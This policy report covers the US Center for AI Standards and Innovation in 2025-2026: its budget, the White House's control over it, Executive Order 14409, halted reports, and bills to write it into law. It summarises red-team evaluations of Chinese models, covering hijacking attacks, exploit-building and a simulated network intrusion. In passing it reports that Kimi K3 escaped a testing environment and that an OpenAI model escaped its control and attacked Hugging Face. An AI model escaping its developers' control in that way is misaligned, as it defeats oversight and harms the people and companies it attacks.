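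Next it added managers and support staff, at about one for every six to ten technical staff, and another 10 per cent of pay for overhead. On top of that subtotal it allowed 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. The costs of the equipped version are:

| Work | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
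| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, work on standards abroad and dealing with industry | 10.2 |
| Everything else, including support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | 32.0 |
| Total | 84.0 |

The percentages give a rough estimate of the number of staff. If staff cost S in total, the budget is S × 1.10 × 1.18, or about 1.3 times S. An $84 million center would therefore spend about $65 million on staff, enough for about 185 people at $350,000 each. A $26 million center could afford about 57.

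This method is reasonable for an office that spends mostly on staff, but it has weaknesses. The think tank admits that using one salary for everybody overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. The model may also count some overhead twice, because it adds 10 per cent after applying a multiplier of 1.8 that already includes NIST's internal operating costs.

The amount for computing is more likely to be too low. The formula gives the equipped center less than $6 million a year for it, and the limited center less than $2 million. When the American and British institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they warned that the model might have done better with a bigger budget for each task. Models can now work on a task for many hours, so a thorough test uses much more computing than it did then. A center that can't afford long runs may underestimate a model's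 capabilities.

The estimate also assumes that the center will take on all the tasks listed in the Action Plan. The plan recommends these tasks but does not require them, as the Institute for Progress notes, and a future administration could drop half of them. The institute also assumed that a limited center would lack the capacity to work with DARPA, yet the center joined DARPA's AI Forge programme on a budget of about $15 million. Either the institute was too pessimistic or the center's part in AI Forge is small.

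The president's $27 million request is almost exactly the estimated cost of the limited version, and about a third of the estimated cost of doing everything the same administration had assigned to the center. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the House bill to write the center into law, has said it needs about $100 million, somewhat more than the think tank's higher figure.

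The think tank thinks the administration could find much of the money without waiting for Congress. It puts NIST's research account at about $1.1 billion and says roughly 70 per cent of that is flexible. This looks too optimistic. The account was larger in 2026, but $405.3 million of it was earmarks that NIST could not use for anything else, which left $843.9 million for the laboratories. If 70 per cent of that was flexible, NIST had about $590 million in flexible money. Raising the center's budget from $11 million to $84 million would take about an eighth of that, while the administration wanted to cut the laboratories by another 13.6 per cent. The appropriators had also told agencies not to reduce any programme listed in their statement without approval.

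Its other suggestions include drawing on a Commerce Department fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and having other agencies pay the center for evaluations. The fund could pay for computing equipment or help the center through a period of stopgap funding, but it would be a poor way to pay permanent staff, for the same reason that the Technology Modernization Fund was. The Institute for Progress also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation that would let companies and philanthropists support parts of NIST. The foundation could pay for fellowships, but money from AI companies would be awkward for an office that tests their models.

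### The comparison with Britain

Britain's AI institute has a much larger budget than the American center, six times as large by some accounts and eight times by others. The accounts most likely differ because they use different figures for the American center. Transformer's 2026 article put British funding at "almost six times" the American level. If that figure is based on the center's $15 million, which includes Technology Modernization Fund money, the British budget is between $85 million and $90 million. That is eight or nine times the center's appropriation alone, which is $10 million or $11 million.

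The British budget that CSIS quoted in 2024, about $65 million, is six and a half times an appropriation of $10 million, so a writer could arrive at "six times" by using that outdated figure and leaving out the fund. The higher ratio is more relevant to the center's position after fiscal 2026, because the fund's money was temporary. If Congress approved $27 million, Britain's budget would be a little over three times as large.

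The Institute for Progress also calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. That is a bad target, because testing a model costs about the same in Washington as in London, and the larger country does not need to repeat each test. The United States does have some reasons to spend more than Britain in absolute terms, since most of the leading developers are American and the center has agreements with five of them. But the center's partners in the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies pay for some of the testing themselves, and that spending does not appear in the center's budget.

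## 2026: directors removed, reports halted and control moved to the White House

While the administration was asking Congress to more than double the center's budget, White House officials were taking over much of its management. In 2026 they removed a director, told the center to stop publishing its reports on AI models, and asked senior staff to report to them. These steps didn't need a vote in Congress or change the center's appropriation.

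### A director who lasted four days

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic.

In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the Pentagon's use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described the designation as effectively a blacklisting. A federal judge concluded that it was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center.

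Burns was removed in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. This increased the government's need for people with first-hand knowledge of these models. Most such people have worked for one of a handful of companies, so even an unwritten rule against hiring Anthropic's former employees would exclude some of the best candidates.

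The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He came to CAISI from the deputy commerce secretary's office, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

The White House also gained a share in running the center at about this time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross to manage it with him. The invitation became public only in October, when a senior Commerce official described it to the news site The Information. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized that report.

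### The agreements disappear from the web

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called CAISI's agreements of 5 May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department took down the section of its website describing the agreements and did not explain why.

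The agreements seem to have survived, since two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models. The White House may not have wanted the Commerce Department to get ahead of it. Axios reported in early May that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting new models, and had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block their release. A White House official said that any policy announcement would "come directly from the president". This is a guess at the motive, but an existing testing scheme with five companies would have made a new one look less necessary.

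### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It came out later than planned because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had objected to a draft that gave the government 90 days to review a model. Sacks dropped his opposition when the period became 30 days, according to the Brennan Center.

Section 3 of the order, in the text that the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) printed, gave agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme. It works roughly as follows:

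1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
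5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can fix their systems early.

Every step that involves a company is voluntary. The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes compulsory licensing or government approval of new models.

The threshold based on a classified test should cover small models that are unusually good at hacking, which the computing threshold in President Biden's order did not. But a developer can't run the classified test itself, as it could calculate its own computing total, so it has to approach the government to find out whether the scheme covers its model.

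| Part of the order | In charge | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests of cyber ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Consulted |
| Final decision on the threshold | NSA director | Not among those the order says to consult |
| Voluntary early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury, consulting NSA, CISA and the national cyber director | None |

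The order does not mention CAISI, which could take part in the scheme only through NIST's director, one of several officials the three lead agencies had to consult. But CAISI already had agreements with the five large developers, a team that knew how to test their models, and its own cybersecurity benchmarks. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

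There is a reasonable case for giving the job to the NSA. Its staff break into and defend computer systems, and know about attacks that CAISI's largely unclassified tests cannot include. The case for the Treasury is weaker. It understands threats to banks, but the Brennan Center argued that it lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks. CISA had lost about a third of its staff.

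The order provided no new money for any of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It added that the voluntary scheme would leave gaps if a major developer stayed out or if 30 days were too short to find the risks.

CAISI kept everything in its mandate that the order did not cover. It could still test whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons, study Chinese models, write guidance, and run its own cybersecurity tests. Officials may also have given it a larger role in practice. Transformer reported in July that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was working on, and by October Reuters described it as part of the administration's framework for testing models before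 deployment.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI could continue to test models and share results inside the government.

The Journal's unnamed sources linked the pause to fears that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House did not give that reason publicly. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies. The week before, OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI.

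### Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models

The same week, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards, to the public. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic then disabled the new model altogether, presumably because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026) called the shutdown an unprecedented result of government pressure.

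The instruction came from the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and Lutnick signed the letter. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, the trouble began when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic's model with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Brennan Center said the apparent concern was that foreign adversaries might use a loophole in the model's restrictions to find software flaws.

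CAISI exists to answer technical questions like this one. Its staff seem to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer, drawing partly on reporting by Politico, concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the outcome. It named seven people who took part in the early discussions of Mythos, none of whom worked at CAISI. They included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and the head of the export-control bureau. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the department had acted.

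Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, pushed for terms more favourable to the industry. The administration also delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer. Transformer found that CAISI was again only peripherally involved.

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, the administration used export law to create what Axios called an effective licensing regime. An elected government is entitled to make such decisions, and a testing office should not make them for it. It is more worrying that the administration decided before anyone could have begun the order's classified tests, and that a complaint from another company seems to have influenced it more than the government's own measurements did.

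Transformer cited another sign of CAISI's weak position. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute had found, but none from CAISI. This is only suggestive, because CAISI gives its findings to developers in confidence and the developers may not have been free to publish them.

### Senator Budd's objection

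Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He asked them to let CAISI continue its mission alongside the NSA and to allow publication of its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

Budd praised the NSA's expertise and agreed with the order's aim of securing critical infrastructure. But he argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build models and tests. Companies deciding which model to build on can't read classified benchmarks. Budd also pointed to CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, which had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models they might otherwise have used.

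In his letter, Budd slightly misread the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order gives the director the final decision on the threshold for covered models, but leaves sharing to the agencies jointly, "as appropriate". Budd's broader concern was still justified, since the order does not require anyone to publish an assessment.

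### What CAISI published after the halt

NIST's website shows that the halt was not complete. CAISI published at least two evaluations of Chinese models after the Journal's report.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a 21-page report dated 8 July. It quotes Z.ai's stock market value on 17 July, so CAISI released or revised it on or after that day. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model in the world when Z.ai released it in June. It was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as an Anthropic model from February 2026.

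In the security tests, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to work as an agent and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

The report also covered American models, so CAISI was still publishing hacking scores for Mythos Preview, the model whose abilities had most alarmed the White House. On ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 reached 21 per cent of the possible milestones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent.

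On 23 July CAISI published a joint evaluation with its British counterpart, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to make it downloadable. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered two main tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
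| ExploitBench: flaws that the model used to run its own code on the target | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated attack on a company network: average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. The institutes took this to mean that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had access to their networks. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker, so a real network would be harder to attack.

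ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". That was too sweeping for the whole period since June, as the center also published draft guidance for public comment that same month. But the claim may well be right about model evaluations since the summer. In late November the center's page on NIST's website still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment among its news.

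The July reports probably appeared because officials either applied the pause only to some models, such as American ones, or approved exceptions one at a time. In either case, the center could test models but would need permission to publish the results, and readers could not tell whether an unfavourable result was missing.

### Fall's resignation and Representative Khanna's letter

The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall had resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the center's acting director. According to Bennet, a department official said that the department expected to name a successor within weeks and that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary. In early November the center still had no permanent director.

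Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for the specific reasons behind the changes of director, the removal of the web page and the halt on reports. He also asked how the department would measure the risks from Chinese models while CAISI had no permanent director, and he requested answers by 1 September.

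He was worried partly by how fast those models were improving. He wrote that some experts thought China was only three to six months behind, and that Kimi K3 had recently escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 roughly fit that range, with a lag of about four months in hacking and six in overall ability.

Khanna's main complaint was that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had told it to study. The published evaluations support him on the facts:

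| Evaluation | Published | Hacking ability | Safeguards | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Yes | In part | No |

However, the evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May had already left out the political tests, a month before the executive order and the halt, so the June instruction can't be why they were first left out. CAISI may have run the tests and kept the results private, or dropped them to save time. Kimi K3's evaluators, for example, had only a week and called their results preliminary.

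Khanna's letter was inconsistent about Fall's departure. Early in the letter he wrote that Fall had resigned, but one of his questions cited public reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both directors. The department's account that Fall's appointment was temporary is plausible, since Fall took over at short notice. But the department did not find a permanent director soon afterwards, which makes its account less convincing.

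Budd, a Republican, and Khanna, a Democrat, had made similar requests seven weeks apart. Both cited competition with China as a reason. Neither asked the administration to publish evaluations of unreleased American models. The center had kept most of those evaluations confidential since it was renamed in 2025.

### A third name and a new task force

The center got its third name after the White House issued the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. The order directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. By 12 October reporters were calling the center CAISSI. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, but the government now uses it for AI in general.

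The White House presented a voluntary accord with AI companies on the same day as the order. Vice President JD Vance spoke in favour of working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. The center would be an obvious candidate to do this, since it already had access to their models.

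Trump instead announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, it is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles. None of the named members came from the Commerce Department or NIST, though the list may have been incomplete.

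### Three officials and a new reporting line

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The report did not name them. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

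The Associated Press (AP) described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials told it that the center's officials had "recently" been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same plan at different stages, or the administration may have settled for an informal arrangement instead of a formal move. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center. It pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science and technology advisers.

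The center legally remained part of NIST and still received its money through NIST's research account. An informal arrangement is easier for the White House because it needs no new law or budget, and it may not count as a reorganization that the department has to explain to congressional appropriators. Outsiders, however, cannot easily tell who is responsible. If the center withholds a report, Congress can question Lutnick and Raman, but the decision may have come from Kratsios or Cairncross.

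### Hostility, security and coordination

Hostility to Anthropic is a good explanation for Burns's removal, though the evidence for it comes from press reports. Four days was too short to judge his work, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, his former employer, was recent. The removal also suggests poor coordination, because someone in the administration had approved a director the White House then rejected.

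Hostility to Anthropic explains the later events less well. Fall had no known connection to the company, and the halt on reports came while he was director. The administration was also divided about Anthropic. In the spring the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the Pentagon's designation, and in June Bessent and Wiles helped the company restore access to its models.

Security alone does not explain a general halt to CAISI's reports. It is a serious reason to withhold some results, because attackers could learn from a detailed report on an unreleased model which safeguards fail and what to try first. But CAISI already shared such results only in confidence. Most of its public reports concerned Chinese models that anyone, including attackers, could download and test. The administration also let CAISI publish its finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to help build an exploit.

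A more ordinary explanation is that officials were setting up a new testing process and did not want another office publishing its own findings in the meantime. This fits the instruction's timing and its reported wording, which tied the pause to carrying out the executive order. It also fits Cairncross's part in both. But the order's deadline for the new process was 1 August, so this explanation weakens the longer the reports stay unpublished after that.

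The White House was right that coordination was poor. In June, CAISI tested Anthropic's model while another part of the Commerce Department restricted it, and Fall and Cairncross were both holding technical meetings in Washington. But the confusion extended beyond the Commerce Department. Axios reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had acted with too little urgency. Moving the center's leaders closer to Cairncross would not settle that dispute. The official who blamed the Commerce Department also worked for the White House, which stood to gain from the move.

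### Independence and influence

Critics of the new arrangement fear that officials will change or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make policy on such powerful technology.

Nobody has produced evidence that the White House changed a result. In the July reports, staff still seem to be reporting what they measured. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other downloadable models, which did not support the administration's case against Chinese AI. But those reports came out before the October plan, and officials can exert political pressure without changing a score. They can decide which models the center tests, how long it has, and whether its results are released. The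 halt in June showed that they were willing to withhold results even when the center's staff still answered to the Commerce Department.

Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a good argument, because in the summer of 2026 CAISI had expertise and some distance from the White House, yet officials largely ignored it when they made their most important decisions about AI models. Advisers who work with Kratsios and Cairncross every day should at least find it easier to be heard.

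Britain's institute suggests that an office can be close to the head of government and still have its findings made public. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, yet AI companies publish the flaws the institute finds. The comparison is limited because the British institute is much larger than the center. An office of the center's size could lose a good part of its management if three senior people spent their time on White House business.

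The hope of more money is plausible but unproven. The administration had asked for a larger budget before the move, but Congress decides whether to provide it, and its members had been asking why they could no longer read the center's reports.

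## Attempts to give the center a basis in law and a better home

Members of Congress have been trying to establish the center in law since April 2024, five months after it was created. Committees have approved three bills that would do so, but by mid-September 2026 none had come to a vote in the full House or Senate.

### The bills of 2024

Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with one more senator from each party. According to the committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*, the act would have authorized the AI Safety Institute at NIST. It would also have set up joint testing facilities with the national laboratories.

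The House had its own bill, H.R. 9497, which its Science Committee passed on 11 September 2024. It called the office a "center" nine months before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did. The Senate bill was similar, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) noted that it told "the Director" to establish the institute without saying which director. Elsewhere in the Senate bill, the word meant the head of the National Science Foundation.

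Support was broad. The endorsers listed in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety, and Humane Intelligence, whose co-founder had welcomed Congress's criticism of NIST's research grants. In the Senate, more than 45 organizations signed a letter of support, warning that without such an institute the country "risks ceding leadership to other countries", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Companies and their critics could both easily support an office that tested models only by agreement.

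Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, was the main opponent. Besides complaining about censorship and regulation, he said the bill would codify "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials" and large technology companies, MeriTalk reported. His worry about White House control turned out to be reasonable, because a Republican White House asked the center's senior officials to report to it in 2026.

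The committee approved the bill by voice vote in July 2024 anyway. Its sponsors then hoped to attach it to the defense bill that Congress passes every year, which had included NIST's main AI law in 2020. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026), it was left out because a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, pushed back. The committee did not formally send the bill to the full Senate until 18 December, as FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) records. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

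Chuck Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule as majority leader, cosponsored the bill. But one determined senator can make a bill take up days of the Senate's time, and leaders rarely give that much time to a small office. The election probably also hurt the bill's chances. The Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's AI order, and after November Republicans had little reason to rush a law protecting an office that the order's supporters had set up.

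Cantwell and Young reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026, with CAISI named in place of the AI Safety Institute, though the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* still used the old name in a heading. Young, who in 2024 had wanted AI to reflect "our democratic values", now wanted it to reflect "American values". The bill's prospects in the Senate are doubtful because Cruz now chairs the committee that would have to approve it.

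### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The House bill that has advanced furthest is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with four cosponsors, including the Science Committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, and the Democrat Valerie Foushee (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. Obernolte and Foushee had both signed the 2023 letter that accused NIST of planning AI safety grants without a competition.

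H.R. 9363 is clearly based on the 2024 House bill. Its statement of purpose is almost the same, but it refers only to evaluating AI systems, whereas the 2024 bill aimed to ensure American leadership in evaluating their "robustness, resilience, and safety".

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text the committee worked from, would require the center's director to:

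- set up voluntary agreements for testing models, in classified or unclassified settings, for risks to national or economic security;
- evaluate models from American developers and from foreign adversaries;
- improve defences against jailbreaks, tampering, data leaks and attempts to copy a model;
- help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards on testing, security and reliability;
- check whether companies follow those standards, and what stops them if they don't;
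- compare the progress of AI in the United States with its progress in rival countries.

The center already does most of this work. The House Science Committee says it added some newer subjects by voice vote: standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their answers, and the study of AI that carries out AI research by itself. Foushee withdrew an amendment on assessing risks to children.

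The director would have 180 days to define the AI systems the law covers, in coordination with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and others. The definition would have to identify a system's "characteristics and capabilities", so the center would not have to use a computing threshold like the one in Biden's order. The center would get no regulatory power.

The director "shall be included" in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convenes, and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This new right could matter more than any of the duties. The text is dated 22 June, ten days after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models with little regard for the center's tests.

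Under the bill, the Commerce secretary could recruit technical experts outside the ordinary federal hiring rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, but could appoint "not more than 15 personnel under this subsection". Because the same subsection also covers the center's ordinary employees, a literal reading would limit the whole center to 15 people, half the number it had in January 2025. The drafters almost certainly meant the cap to cover only the specially paid experts. Even so, 15 is a small number for an office that has to compete with AI companies for staff. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it because he did not yet know the right number.

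The section would also expire five years after enactment, although the bill authorizes funding through fiscal 2032. If the president signed the bill in early 2027, the center would lose its legal basis in early 2032, with several months of authorized funding left. It could presumably continue by executive decision, as it does now.

The committee's text of the bill allows, but does not require, the secretary to study moving the center out of NIST. The study would consider only whether to transfer it to another Commerce agency or create a new agency within the department. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had also privately discussed placing it in the Departments of Energy, War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) or State.

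### Why the sum stayed at $20 million

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, double what Congress allowed for 2026. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million. He withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the center needed and that the amount would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. Babin also wanted a higher sum but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill", Roll Call reported.

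Two people familiar with the discussions gave Transformer a more practical reason, which was that the sponsors had already asked for as much as they could. Under a House procedural rule, a bill cannot authorize more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and the center's ceiling was $20 million.

Other conditions come from the House Majority Leader's *119th Congress Floor Protocols*, which guide the leadership in deciding which bills to schedule. Members can still introduce a bill that ignores the protocols, but it is unlikely to get a vote. One protocol requires programmes to end by a fixed date, which probably explains the five-year limit.

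President Trump requested about $27 million for the center in fiscal 2027, about $7 million more than the bill meant to strengthen it would authorize. This may not matter much in practice, because Congress can appropriate more than it has authorized. But an appropriator who wanted to limit the center's funding could cite the bill's $20 million as the figure its own supporters had agreed on.

Obernolte still wants the larger sum. At a House hearing in July, he said the true need was close to $100 million a year. He cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, according to FedScoop. She had also withdrawn an amendment of her own, on appropriations and the "reimbursement of loans", which may have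 concerned the center's $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund.

The EPIC Act, introduced in the last Congress and again in this one, would create a privately funded NIST Foundation to help get around the limits on public money. The Institute for Progress says the center would still need appropriations for its core work. A foundation would be useful for bringing in researchers for a year or two and could keep paying them through a stopgap budget. But the RAND dispute showed how quickly Congress becomes suspicious of private money in this field.

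H.R. 9363 then stalled. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the committee's vote on 25 June as the latest action, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A unanimous committee vote would help them, but the 2024 bills also had support from both parties.

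### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also released a much more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act. It ran to 269 pages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the draft would give the center $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 and special authority to hire technical experts. It would also move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department.

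The center would need the money because the draft would change what kind of office it is. The scheme works as follows:

1. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks.
2. The center's director licenses private auditors, called independent verification organizations.
3. The developer has to retain at least one licensed auditor.
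4. The auditor assesses whether the framework reduces the risks to an acceptable level. The risks include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

All frontier developers, large or small, would also have to report serious safety incidents to the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Companies currently have no duty to report anything to the center.

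In a document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the sponsors argue that private auditors are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". That may be true, and using them would let a small center oversee more testing than it could do itself. But the developer picks and presumably pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The center's power to withhold or revoke a license would be the main check on this. Transformer also notes that developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations.

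In its new role, the center might also lose some of the companies' goodwill. It would decide who may audit them and receive compulsory reports of their accidents, which would make it more like a regulator, and their lawyers would treat it as one.

The draft's limit on state laws hurt it most. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state AI laws for three years, though the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it would spare a bill that Illinois legislators had just passed on transparency for the largest models. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A House Democratic commission on AI also criticized it, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American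 AI Act* (2026).

The sponsors offered federal audits in return for fewer state rules. Transformer judged that the limit on state rules was too broad for most Democrats and had "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress. This also set back the center, although nobody objected mainly to its budget or its place in law.

Lawmakers have since tried to pass the draft in pieces. H.R. 9363 contains a version of the center's authorization without the $100 million. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, contains the draft's audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Neither the committee's text of H.R. 9363 nor any law moves the center out of NIST, but that proposal could return after the midterm elections.

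### Where the center could go

Part of the argument for leaving NIST is that the Commerce Department's purpose, promoting economic growth, could conflict with a safety office's job when a test finds something that ought to delay a profitable product. The center's lack of influence in 2026 strengthened the argument. The table gives rough judgements of the main alternatives, based largely on how the bodies concerned fared in 2025 and 2026.

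| Home | Technical staff | Access to secrets | Independence | Freedom to publish | Exposure to cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Good, with laboratories to borrow from | Through other agencies | Moderate | Strong tradition, but officials halted reports in 2026 | High |
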